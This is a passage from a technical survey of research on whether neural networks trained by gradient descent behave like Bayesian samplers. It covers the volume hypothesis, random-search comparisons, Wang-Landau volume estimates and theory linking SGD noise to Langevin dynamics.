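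| MNIST, SGD | 97.70% | 99.96% | 1.88% / 1.61% |
| Film reviews, Adadelta | 77.0% | 54.1% | 5.22% / 5.04% |
| Radar signals, Adam | 99.8% | 43.1% | 4.59% / 5.41% |
| MNIST with 20% of training labels randomized, SGD | 24.3% | 99.3% | 13.4% / 5.80% |

Adadelta, like Adam, adapts the step size for each weight. The film reviews came from the website IMDb, and an LSTM, a type of network that read them as sequences, classified them as positive or negative. A low overlap can mean only that the samples were too small for the same rare functions to appear in both. For the reviews, only 2,200 training runs were feasible. Average errors don't have this problem, and they are close in the first three rows.

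SGD and the posterior did not agree closely in the last row, where a fifth of the training labels were random and the network had to fit them anyway. SGD made more than twice as many test errors as the posterior. It found nearly all the functions with high posterior probability, but three quarters of its own probability went to functions that never appeared in the Gaussian process samples. Scarce data had a similar effect. With 1,000 training images instead of 10,000, the functions sampled from the Gaussian process accounted for only about 40% of the probability of those found by Adagrad, another variant of SGD.

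Mingard and colleagues offer an explanation that fits this pattern. They treat the training loss as a landscape over weight space, in which each function that fits the data occupies a basin. If the basins' volumes differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, a large basin will almost certainly also be reached from a large region of starting points. Random labels make the volumes more equal, and then the details of the optimiser can determine where a run ends. The researchers compare this with evolution, where the RNA structures that random genetic sequences most often produce are also the ones that evolutionary search tends to reach first. They present the argument as a heuristic. It predicts good agreement when the data strongly favour a few functions, and gives no reason to expect it in other cases.

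The choice of optimiser has measurable effects even with clean labels. The posterior for MNIST does not depend on the optimiser, but with cross-entropy loss and batches of 128 images, the average test error was 1.02% for RMSprop, 1.23% for Adadelta, 2.20% for Adam and 2.63% for Adagrad. Adam's error fell to 1.13% with batches of 32 and rose to 2.67% with batches of 512, where quadrupling the step size lowered it to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, larger batches gave lower test error instead. Training for 64 more passes after the network classified every training image correctly lowered Adam's test error to about 1.7% and brought its probabilities closer to the posterior.

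The paper calls these effects "second order" and distinguishes why a network that could fit the data in $10^{30}$ ways generalizes at all from how to improve a network that already generalizes. It attributes the first to the prior and the second partly to the optimiser. This is a fair reading of the numbers, though an engineer would consider the difference between 1.02% and 2.63% large.

Changing the architecture shifts the optimiser's distribution over functions and the Bayesian posterior together. One experiment added max-pooling to a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Convolutional networks scan an image with small filters, and max-pooling keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. The average error with Adam fell from 2.25% to 1.96%, and the most likely function with a single error became more probable under both the optimiser and the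 posterior.

### Weakening the prior on purpose

This evidence is only correlational. The simplicity bias of most networks is hard to change much, so it is hard to rule out that some other property could be responsible for their good performance. In 2025 Mingard and colleagues made the bias adjustable by replacing the ReLUs with tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve between $-1$ and $1$, and varying $\sigma_w$, which sets the spread of the random initial weights. With a large $\sigma_w$, a deep tanh network becomes chaotic (small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer), and its simplicity bias weakens. ReLU networks show almost no such change.

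The network had ten layers of 40 units and learned functions of seven bits from 64 of the 128 inputs. For each target function, it was trained to zero error from 1,000 random starts, once with $\sigma_w = 1$ and once with $\sigma_w = 8$, which gives a weaker bias toward simple functions. On simple targets, the network with the weaker bias generalized significantly worse. It typically settled on functions more complex than the target, while the network with the stronger bias typically settled on simpler ones. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both networks did poorly.

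The weaker bias is still strong in absolute terms. At $\sigma_w = 8$, the simplest functions have an estimated $10^{25}$ times the average probability. But this bias is too weak to offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases, while the bias at $\sigma_w = 1$ nearly offsets it. If the probability of a function fell only as $2^{-0.8K}$ with its complexity $K$, instead of $2^{-K}$, the functions of complexity 100 would together have about a thousand times as much probability as those of complexity 50. A random draw from such a prior will almost always be complex, and SGD did not correct for this.

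Another test kept only the trained networks whose functions stayed within a chosen complexity limit. Raising the limit above the target's complexity steadily increased the error of a learner that picks uniformly among the functions that fit the data. The error of the network with $\sigma_w = 1$ hardly changed, because training seldom produced the more complex functions that the higher limit allowed.

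Changing $\sigma_w$ affects more than the prior, however. The same number determines where SGD starts and how large the gradients are along the way, so poor generalization alone wouldn't prove that the prior was to blame. A second result helps here, because the authors predicted what SGD would learn without using SGD. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of all inputs fits $m$ independently chosen examples with probability $(1-\epsilon)^m$. One that is wrong on 10% of inputs, for example, survives 64 examples about once in 850 attempts. Multiplying this likelihood by the prior gives a prediction for the complexity of the learned function, averaged over training sets of size $m$:

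$$\langle P(K \mid S) \rangle_m \;\propto\; P(K)\, \big\langle (1-\epsilon)^m \big\rangle_{\text{5 best at } K} .$$

Here $P(K)$ is the total prior probability of functions with complexity $K$, measured on random networks. The second factor is an average over the five most accurate functions found at that complexity. It depends on the target and the amount of data, but not on the network.

The prediction captured the main trends in 1,000 trained networks for each of several training set sizes and three targets. It did so for both values of $\sigma_w$, including the less biased network's drift toward complex functions. Averaging over one function or 50 instead of five made little difference. The calculation doesn't include the optimizer, so the prediction's success is good evidence that the prior caused the difference in generalization. The prediction is much coarser than the comparison on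 MNIST, though, because it gives only the complexity of the learned function, and many functions share each level of complexity.

The paper also reports experiments with tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Larger $\sigma_w$ and more layers again led to worse generalization. On MNIST, larger $\sigma_w$ also made complex functions more common among random networks, with complexity measured by how many images lie close to a class boundary. These systems were too large to calculate the likelihood, so the argument here relies on their resemblance to the seven-bit case.

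### Harder tasks and weaker claims

The method needs up to a million training runs, so researchers can only use it on small problems. The tasks in the 2020 study were also easy, with only two classes, and the networks usually made few errors. According to the argument about basins, agreement should be best under these conditions. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the optimiser's own bias may be larger on problems with higher error. By 2025, they thought that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 probably came from biases that the optimiser adds to the initial preference for simplicity.

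*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the literal hypothesis, that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, "likely false" for practical networks. The paper keeps it as a starting point for a weaker version, in which the architecture makes simple functions abundant in weight space and the optimiser only has to choose reasonably fairly among weights with low loss.

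*Almost Bayesian* (2025) trained many identical networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to separate two interlocking crescents of points, and approximated the posterior with a version of gradient descent that adds random noise to each step. The solutions were then sorted into clusters. SGD ended in one cluster more often than the posterior would predict. The two distributions nearly matched after SGD's was tempered, which changes how strongly a distribution favours its most likely outcomes. The strength of tempering was chosen by how well different values fitted SGD's results, so some of the agreement comes from the fitting.

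### Is "Bayesian" the right word?

A blog post that summarized this research for a wider audience was first titled "Neural networks are fundamentally Bayesian" and later retitled *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian*. The forum post *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* accepts the label as reasonable but argues that the result can be described more directly. In its description, once every weight setting that gets a training image wrong is excluded, SGD tends to find the functions that occupy more of the remaining volume in weight space.

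With an all-or-nothing likelihood, a function's posterior probability is its share of the parameter volume that fits the training data, weighted by the initialization distribution. The Bayesian and volume descriptions are therefore mathematically the same, and no experiment could decide between them. The disagreement is over the word "Bayesian", which readers may take to mean that the network weighs evidence or that its conclusions are rational. A correlation between volumes and training outcomes supports neither claim.

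"Bayesian" also has a stricter meaning that a single trained network fails to satisfy. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2019) argues that the distinguishing property of a Bayesian approach is marginalization, rather than having a prior or using Bayes' rule. Marginalization means averaging predictions over all the weight settings the data allow, weighted by their posterior probability. For example, after the threshold unit with sixteen settings has learned that (1,1) has label 1, the Bayesian prediction is that (0,0) has label 1 with probability 3/4. Any one trained unit outputs only 0 or 1, and the 3/4 appears only as a frequency over many units trained from different starts. Even if $P_{\text{SGD}}$ and $P_B$ were identical, training once would produce a single sample from the posterior, which would not show the uncertainty.

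Averaging the predictions of several trained networks recovers some of the averaging over the posterior that a single network omits. Wilson regards these deep ensembles as approximate Bayesian marginalization, and Mingard and colleagues say that their results give a further reason to use them for measuring uncertainty. In this sense, "approximate Bayesian inference" describes a collection of trained networks better than it describes a single network.

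In the comments on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a reader called interstice raised a more substantial objection, that the Gaussian process may be the wrong model of training. Interstice was not surprised that the two distributions agreed on test images similar to the training images, but expected them to diverge on harder problems. For example, a network trained by SGD can develop a unit that responds to cars. An infinitely wide random network has to approximate that unit by combining a huge number of random features, which interstice guessed would generalize less well.

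Mingard replied that the Gaussian process was used only to estimate the volume of each function near the point where training starts, so its inability to learn features didn't matter. In his view, narrow networks need learned features to fit the data with few units, but the features don't improve the inductive bias. The critic answered that one could make a narrow network fit by widening it, by redrawing all its weights until they fit, or by training it with SGD, and saw no reason why all three should favour the same functions. A colleague of Mingard's said he knew of no evidence that trained networks consistently beat the matching Gaussian processes by a significant margin, but agreed that the problems tested so far were too small to settle the question. Mingard called his own position a conjecture and said he would accept it only once someone had found a rigorous way to compare SGD with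 random sampling in networks of finite width.

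## Networks found by random search instead of gradient descent

Guess and Check, which redraws the weights until they fit the training data, makes the comparison that Mingard asked for, between SGD and random sampling in networks of finite width. It needs no Gaussian process. To end at function $f$ on draw number $k$, the first $k-1$ draws must fail and the next must compute $f$. For any $f$ that fits the training set, adding up these chances over all $k$ gives

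$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \big(1-P(S)\big)^{k-1}\, P(f) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)} = P_B(f \mid S) .$$

This is exact for a network of any width or depth.

Random search is slow because it takes $1/P(S)$ draws on average. A function that labels images by coin flips fits $n$ examples from two classes with probability $2^{-n}$, which is one in 65,536 for 16 examples and one in 4.3 billion for 32. Random networks can do better or worse than this (their bias toward constant answers hurts when both labels occur), but the number of draws still grows exponentially with $n$. With ten classes, random guessing fits with probability $10^{-n}$, so 30 examples would take about $10^{30}$ draws. The image experiments have therefore used two classes and at most 32 training examples.

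### Sixteen images and a bad starting point

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) named the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. An earlier study, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, had trained one image network with eleven gradient methods and two gradient-free methods, and all thirteen generalized far better than a linear model. Chiang and colleagues went further by replacing the search with Guess and Check, which draws weights uniformly from between $-1$ and $1$ until the network fits the training set. They tested it on LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, which had to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images given 2 to 32 examples. Bad solutions existed, since LeNet could fit the training set and still misclassify 10,000 test images. Yet the randomly drawn networks did much better than linear models, and about as well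 as networks trained by SGD.

The similarity held only between networks with similar losses. Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network that already classifies every training image correctly can push its cross-entropy loss towards zero, so the researchers first rescaled each layer to a standard size. They then sorted the networks into bins by loss and compared accuracy within each bin. In slides on the work, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do much better without the bins, because most of the random networks have high losses.

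That concession matters for the Bayesian claim because the posterior $P_B(f \mid S)$ includes every fitting network in proportion to its prior probability, whatever its loss. A match within loss bins supports only the narrower claim that, at a given loss, the method used to find the weights makes little difference to accuracy. Chiang and colleagues also tried larger training sets, using searches that improve the weights step by step without gradients. Accuracy was again similar to SGD's, but they note that this doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis.

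The match within bins also turned out to depend on how SGD was initialized. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison with 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, collecting 2,000 networks that fit the training images for each method. Initial weights as large as those Chiang and colleagues used make the network's outputs large, so the loss is close to zero and the gradients almost vanish as soon as every training image is classified correctly. SGD then practically stops, often with the boundary still very close to some training images. With this initialization, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and Guess and Check averaged 82.8%. With Kaiming initialization, the usual choice, which scales a layer's weights according to its number of inputs, SGD reached 96.3%.

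The smaller weights did not help Guess and Check. If a ReLU network has no bias terms, halving all the weights in a layer halves the outputs and changes none of the predicted labels. The prior and posterior over functions are therefore the same at every scale, but the distribution of functions that SGD finds depends heavily on the scale. That distribution therefore cannot match the posterior at every scale, and at the scale where the average accuracies of SGD and Guess and Check match, SGD hardly trains.

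The length of training does not seem to explain the difference in results. Mingard and colleagues normally stopped a run once it made no training errors, while Peleg and Hein continued for 60 passes through the data. But after a single pass, SGD's networks had losses similar to those of random networks and were still more accurate than random networks with the same loss. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by Guess and Check, which already fitted the training images. Further training improved nearly all of them, until they were no different from networks trained in the ordinary way. SGD was moving them away from typical networks that fit the data, towards a small part of weight space where networks generalize better.

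Peleg and Hein then varied the width and depth of three kinds of network. Making the networks wider improved SGD's accuracy but barely changed Guess and Check's accuracy or its chance of fitting the data, so they conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD. Adding layers lowered Guess and Check's accuracy, while SGD's accuracy either fell too or stayed level, so Peleg and Hein attribute the harm from depth to the architecture.

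Chiang and colleagues had reported that greater width also makes networks found by random search more accurate. Peleg and Hein attribute this to how the loss was normalized. Among networks in the same bin of the original normalized loss, wider ones are more accurate. If the loss is instead normalized based on how steeply the output changes with the input, wider networks in the same bin are less accurate. Average accuracy over all networks that fit the training data hardly changes with width. This average is the quantity the posterior defines, and it needs no normalization.

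SGD does not sample from the posterior for training sets this small. We would expect this from Mingard and colleagues' argument about basins, since a huge variety of functions fit 16 images and none of them dominates. The result is little evidence about training on thousands of images, where Guess and Check is infeasible.

### Measuring volume without waiting for a fit

Physicists have a similar problem when they want to know how many arrangements of a material's atoms have a given energy, because some energies are far too rare to turn up in random samples. The Wang-Landau algorithm, published in 2001, solves it with a random walk that learns to visit rare and common energies equally often. Pakman and colleagues adapted it to networks whose weights can only be $-1$ or $1$. Let $g(A,Q)$ be the number of weight settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. For $N$ weights, these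 counts add up to $2^N$. The walk starts with the guess $g = 1$ everywhere and a correction factor $c = e \approx 2.718$, and repeats three steps:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies, $A'$ and $Q'$.
2. Accept the change with probability $\min\big(1,\; g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\big)$, and otherwise undo it.
3. Multiply the estimate of $g$ at the current pair of accuracies by $c$.

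Each time the walk visits a pair of accuracies, the third step makes it less likely to return there, which pushes the walk from common regions into rare ones. If one pair has a million times as many weight settings as another, the walk visits them equally often only once its estimates for the two also differ by a factor of about a million. When the visits are roughly even, the algorithm replaces $c$ with $\sqrt{c}$ and continues with finer corrections. It uses the test labels to guide the measurement, not to train a network. At perfect training accuracy, the value of $Q$ with the largest $g$ is the test accuracy that Guess and Check would be most likely to reach if it were feasible to run.

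Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied this method to a small problem before the dispute over LeNet began. The network had to tell apart two interlocking spirals, using 40 points on them. At the training losses that gradient descent reached, the average network in weight space had a test accuracy of 83% to 87%, depending on network size and training time. Networks trained by gradient descent had a test accuracy of 71% to 78%.

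Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this to larger problems. They treated the weights as the positions of atoms and the training loss as energy, which let them use simulation methods from molecular physics that move all the weights at once. "Entropy" in their title means the logarithm of volume in weight space. On 250 MNIST images in all ten classes, the typical network with a training loss of about 0.04 classified about 76% of test images correctly, compared with 68% for SGD with a tuned step size and batch size. As a check, they ran an ordinary low-temperature simulation of the same network. Its test accuracy rose slowly towards 76%, even when they compared only moments with nearly the same training loss.

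Typical networks also beat SGD-trained networks at predicting house prices from 730 examples and at telling deer from frogs with 2,500 photographs. They were slightly better or about equal at predicting the electronic properties of polymers, where the team retrained only the last part of a pretrained model. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* extends the approach to grokking, in which networks begin to generalize long after fitting their training data.

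These results favour the volume hypothesis, but they are not evidence that SGD samples from the posterior. If typical networks are better than trained ones, SGD departs from the posterior in the opposite direction from the one Peleg and Hein found. The advantage of typical networks also shrank as networks grew wider. In a regression task on 250 points, it had disappeared at a width of 1,000 units (about a million weights), which is close to the width of the MNIST network on which Mingard and colleagues found their agreement. The MNIST network of Yang and colleagues had 362 weights, so it was barely overparameterized.

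### The gap at 30, 300 and 600 examples

Pakman and colleagues tried to reconcile the two sides. They noticed that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues had mostly used hundreds, and suspected that the answer depends on the amount of data. They trained networks on 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with all ten classes. Their base model has one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights. A deeper model adds a second convolutional layer, and a wider one doubles the number of hidden units in the first fully connected layer.

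For comparison, they trained the same networks with SGD and with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step. Both methods store real-valued weights, but the network computes with only their signs. For the base model on MNIST, random sampling reaches 28.5% accuracy with 30 examples and 75.0% with 600, while full-batch gradient descent reaches 58.7% and 88.5%. The table shows the advantage of gradient training over random sampling, in percentage points, for 30, 300 and 600 examples in that order.

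| Data and model | Full-batch advantage | SGD advantage |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 / 16.6 / 13.5 | 27.4 / 11.7 / 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 / 8.3 / 12.6 | 16.7 / 6.5 / 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 / 15.4 / 11.9 | 27.1 / 14.9 / 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 / 14.4 / 9.1 | 24.6 / 7.3 / 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 / 11.3 / 5.4 | 17.5 / 6.1 / 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 / 15.5 / 11.5 | 25.6 / 14.9 / 11.7 |

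In all twelve comparisons, the gap at 600 examples was less than half the gap at 30. In four of them it grew again between 300 and 600, and it never fell below 5.4 points. Full-batch training beat SGD in 16 of the 18 cases, so gradient descent's advantage over random sampling doesn't come from the randomness of SGD's batches.

Some of the narrowing is unavoidable, because two methods that both approach 100% accuracy must end up close together in percentage points. The ratio of their errors did not always shrink. On MNIST with the base model and 30 training examples, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent, and with 600 examples it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

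The density curves also narrowed as the training set grew. With 30 images, the networks that fit the training set varied widely in test accuracy, and gradient descent found unusually accurate ones. With 600, most of the networks that fit had nearly the same accuracy, which was closer to that of networks trained by gradient descent. Pakman and colleagues take this to mean that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more with more data.

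But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Zhang used only 40 data points, hardly more than Peleg and Hein, and found that typical networks did better than trained ones. Yang and colleagues found the same with 250 MNIST images, but with 300, Pakman and colleagues' binary networks did 6 to 17 points worse than networks trained by gradient descent. These studies differ in many other ways, including the number of weights, the values the weights can take, and whether the researchers compared networks at equal loss or at zero error.

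The results also differ on network size. Peleg and Hein found that width made no difference to random networks and that depth hurt. Pakman and colleagues found that width helped and depth had mixed effects. Zhang found that width hurt when the network had to fit all 40 points, and that depth helped. It is still unknown whether the volume hypothesis holds for wide and deep networks. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) approaches this question with theorems instead of experiments.

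Larger experiments of this kind will be slow. Each walk has to evaluate the network on the full training and test sets after every proposed flip, and the longest run took 645 hours (nearly four weeks) for 600 images. To save time, Pakman and colleagues measured only weight settings with at most five training errors and test accuracies within a band about ten points wide around the peak.

### Three versions of the volume hypothesis

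Some of the disagreement comes from people testing different claims under one name. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, by Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose, separates three. In the strong version, the probability that training ends at weights $\theta$ is proportional to

$$\rho(\theta)\, e^{-L(\theta)},$$

where $\rho$ is the initialization density and $L$ the training loss. This is a Bayesian posterior over individual weight settings, with the loss taking the place of the all-or-nothing rule.

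Scherlis and Belrose give two reasons to think the strong version fails for real networks. First, gradient descent with suitable added noise would eventually sample from this posterior, but it would take unrealistically long to explore all of weight space. Second, even near a single minimum, gradient descent distributes runs differently from the posterior. Suppose the loss there is a bowl that curves four times as steeply in one direction as in another. Plain gradient descent shrinks the distance to the bottom like $e^{-t}$ in the gentle direction and like $e^{-4t}$ in the steep one. If many runs start with equal spread in both directions, then at $t = 3$ their spread in the gentle direction is $e^{9}$, or about 8,100, times their spread in the steep one. Under the posterior, the ratio would be at most 2. Noise of equal strength in every direction would correct this, but SGD's noise is stronger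 where the loss is steeper.

The basin version holds that training ends in each low-loss region in proportion to the prior probability of the neighbourhood around it. Unlike the strong version, it makes no claim about how runs are distributed within a region. If all the weights in a region compute the same function, that distribution doesn't affect a comparison of functions. The basin version is therefore much closer to $P_{\text{SGD}}(f \mid S) \approx P_B(f \mid S)$ than the strong version is.

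A third version allows the optimiser some favouritism. Take two regions of weight space, $A$ and $B$, which both have low training loss. Let $\mu_0$ be the prior probability of a region, and let $d$ be the average factor by which training has raised the probability density there. Then

$$\log \frac{P(\text{end in } A)}{P(\text{end in } B)} = \log \frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)} + \log \frac{d(A)}{d(B)} .$$

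In the strong version, the last term is zero when the two regions have the same loss. The third version requires only that the volume term be larger than the density term. If $A$ has $10^{20}$ times the volume of $B$, and the optimiser is $10^5$ times as likely to end in a given unit of volume in $B$ as in $A$, training still ends in $A$ about $10^{15}$ times as often as in $B$. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, the density term was larger. SGD found networks with 96% accuracy even though they filled only a small part of the fitting volume.

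Pakman and colleagues instead define the hypothesis by test accuracy, and say it explains less than it seems to. Whether a weight setting generalizes well depends on the test data as well as the weights, so it can't be a basic fact about a network that good solutions fill most of the volume. They regard this as a consequence of simplicity bias in cases where the true function is simple.

### The volume around one trained network

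Scherlis and Belrose also developed a way to measure volume in networks far too large for a Wang-Landau walk. Starting from the trained weights, they move in random directions until the network's outputs change by a set amount. If $r(u)$ is the distance travelled in direction $u$ and the network has $n$ weights, the enclosed volume is proportional to the average of $r(u)^n$. They weight the volume by the initialization distribution, because some directions never change the outputs and would make the unweighted volume infinite.

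When a network has millions of weights, the longest direction accounts for nearly all of this average, and a few thousand random directions will almost certainly miss it. The estimates are therefore lower bounds. Scherlis and Belrose improve them by sampling the flatter directions more often, using statistics that the Adam optimiser already collects during training.

For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate that a random draw from the initialization distribution would land in this neighbourhood with a probability of

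$$\frac{1}{10^{\,3.6 \times 10^8}} ,$$

or one in a number with 360 million zeros. The neighbourhood contains networks whose predictions differ from the trained model's by less than 0.01 nats on average (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.4 bits). The figure rules out Guess and Check for language models, but it is not evidence against the volume hypothesis, which concerns how the volumes of different solutions compare. It isn't the prior probability of the model's function either. Reordering the hidden units within a layer gives a different weight setting that computes the same function, and the estimate covers the surroundings of only one such setting.

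Comparisons between networks are more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained a network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10 while penalizing it for correct answers on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network still fitted the training set, but it generalized worse than a normal one. By the end of training, the volume around it was also smaller than the volume around the normal network, though it had been larger earlier in training. Scherlis and Belrose say their results are broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis, but that confirming or refuting any particular version will take more research.

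### Sharp minima that generalize

The link between volume and generalization is more complicated than experiments with poisoned networks suggest. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) compared networks trained on small datasets with networks trained on larger, correctly labelled ones. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so training on those 60 could have found it. Fan and colleagues measured how far they could move each network's weights in random directions before its loss on the 60 images rose above a threshold.

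The network trained on 60 images ended in a much larger region of low loss than the network trained on the full set. Its minimum was flat, meaning that small changes to the weights barely raised the loss, while the other network's minimum was sharp. Yet test accuracy was about 67.5% for networks trained on 60 images and 97.7% for those trained on the full set. This contradicts the popular idea that flat minima generalize better, at least for small training sets, but it fits the claim that gradient descent tends to end in large regions. Weights that generalize well existed, but training on 60 images missed them because they occupied so little space.

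As the researchers added data, nearly every minimum shrank, and those that conflicted with the new images soon vanished. The rest mostly kept their order of size. Conditioning a fixed prior on the data would produce the same pattern. The minimum found by training on 60,000 images ends up the largest because the minima that were larger have vanished.

Most sharp minima generalize poorly, though a few generalize very well. Adding mislabelled images equal to about 3% of the training set produced minima with noticeably smaller volumes, and those generalized worse. Fan and colleagues also found that, for a fixed training set, an optimiser designed to seek flat minima gave larger volumes and modestly better accuracy.

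Classifying points on a rolled-up surface and doing arithmetic modulo 97 didn't fit the pattern. With enough training data, the networks that gradient descent found for these two tasks sometimes had smaller volumes than networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues reply that many small minima can together occupy more space than one large one, so gradient descent might still be favouring the group with the larger total volume. That may be right, but measuring one minimum at a time can't show it, because nobody knows how many others there are.

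## Mathematical accounts of when gradient descent samples a posterior

Theorists can avoid hunting for minima one at a time by working out the whole distribution of weights that a training rule produces in the long run. The simplest case is Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise added at every step. If $L(\theta)$ is the training loss summed over all examples, each step is

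$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta) + \sqrt{2\eta T}\, z ,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $z$ is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. The constant $T$ sets the amount of noise, and physicists call it the temperature. If the steps are small and the process runs long enough, the probability density of finding the weights at $\theta$ becomes proportional to $e^{-L(\theta)/T}$.

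For a suitable loss, this distribution is a Bayesian posterior. Suppose $L$ is the negative log-likelihood plus a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2/2$ on large weights. Then $e^{-L}$ is proportional to the likelihood times a Gaussian prior with variance $1/\lambda$ for each weight, so at $T=1$ the weights follow the posterior. This likelihood is usually graded, while the one used in $P_B(f \mid S)$ is all-or-nothing, so the two posteriors differ somewhat.

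The prior here comes from the penalty, because the long-run distribution of the process doesn't depend on the initial weights. The initialization defines the function prior $P(f)$, so the process samples from a posterior based on $P(f)$ only if the penalty matches the initialization. For Gaussian initial weights with variance $\sigma^2$, this means $\lambda = 1/\sigma^2$.

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, worked out what Langevin dynamics implies for the choice between minima. At $T=1$, the chance of ending in a particular bowl of the loss landscape is proportional to the integral of $e^{-L}$ over that bowl. For a bowl with lowest loss $L_{\min}$ and curvatures $a_1, a_2, \dots$ in its different directions, this is roughly proportional to

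$$e^{-L_{\min}} \prod_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{a_i}} .$$

If two equally deep bowls differ in only one direction, with curvature 1 in one bowl and 100 in the other, Langevin dynamics will end in the flatter bowl ten times as often. It therefore behaves much as the basin version of the volume hypothesis predicts.

### Noise from batches

Ordinary SGD has no added noise, but its gradients are noisy because each comes from a small batch of examples. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, showed that SGD with a constant step size can behave like Langevin dynamics near a minimum. Their derivation assumes that the noise is Gaussian, that it has the same covariance throughout the region, that the steps are small, and that the loss is a bowl that curves upwards in every direction. If $A$ is the matrix of curvatures, $C$ the covariance of the gradient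 noise from a single example, and $B$ the batch size, the long-run covariance $\Sigma$ of the weights satisfies

$$\Sigma A + A \Sigma = \frac{\eta}{B}\, C .$$

In this equation, $A$ and $\eta$ refer to the average loss per example, not the sum. In a regression on wine quality, the measured covariance closely matched the prediction.

Whether the result is a posterior depends on $C$. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1^2 + 100\,\theta_2^2)$, with curvature 1 in one direction and 100 in the other. In a direction with curvature $a$, the pull towards the minimum reduces the variance $V$ of the weights at a rate of $2aV$, while noise of strength $s$ increases it at a rate of $2Ts$. The two balance when

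$$V = \frac{T s}{a} .$$

If the noise is equally strong in both directions ($s = 1$), the variances are $T$ and $T/100$, matching the posterior at temperature $T$. If the noise is proportional to the curvature ($s = a$), both variances are $T$. The distribution of SGD's weights is then circular, while the posterior is an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide. Changing the temperature changes only the size of the circle, so it can't make the two distributions match.

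SGD's noise is closer to the second kind, since it is stronger where the loss is steeper. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the noise as extremely uneven, and *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) cites earlier work in which the noise's covariance aligned with the curvature of the loss.

The average loss can be the same despite this difference. If the noise in the example stays proportional to curvature but is scaled down until its total strength over the two directions equals that of the even noise, both variances are about $0.02\,T$. The average loss is then $T$ for both kinds of noise, although with the scaled-down noise the weights spread only about a seventh as far in the gentle direction as they do in the posterior. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) makes the same point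 for the general case and recommends measuring each direction separately.

Mandt and colleagues proposed correcting SGD by multiplying each step by $\frac{2B}{N} C^{-1}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. SGD then moves less in the noisy directions, and under their assumptions its long-run distribution is exactly the posterior. The matrix $C$ has one row and one column for every weight, so the correction is impractical for large networks. With a single step size for all directions, the best match to the posterior is $\eta = 2B/(N\bar{c})$, where $\bar{c}$ is the average noise variance per weight. For 60,000 examples, batches of 100 and $\bar{c} = 1$, that is about 0.003. People who train networks choose the step size for speed and accuracy, so they would choose this value only by accident.

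Smith and Le tested a looser version of the temperature idea, in which the amount of noise matters more than its shape, though they acknowledge that SGD's noise is uneven. They measured the amount of noise by a scale of about $\eta N/B$ and trained a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 MNIST images. Test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size grew in proportion to the step size over two orders of magnitude, and in proportion to the amount of data for training sets above about 20,000 images. They attribute this to noise driving SGD out of sharp minima into broader ones that have more posterior probability. The experiments are good evidence that the noise scale matters, but other theories in which noise favours broad minima would predict the same pattern.

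The other assumptions are also approximations. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (2026) gives the exact long-run variance for even noise and steps of finite size, which is larger than the Langevin value by a factor of $1/(1 - \eta a/2)$. With $\eta = 0.01$, the exact variance is 0.5% larger in a direction with curvature 1 and twice as large in a direction with curvature 100. Smith and Le checked whether the noise is Gaussian for one weight just after initialization. The distribution of its gradients from single images had two peaks, but the distribution of averages over 30 images was close to a bell curve. Other studies have found heavy tails, meaning that very large gradients, which can move the weights a long way in one step, are much more common than in a Gaussian.

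### Loops instead of a resting distribution

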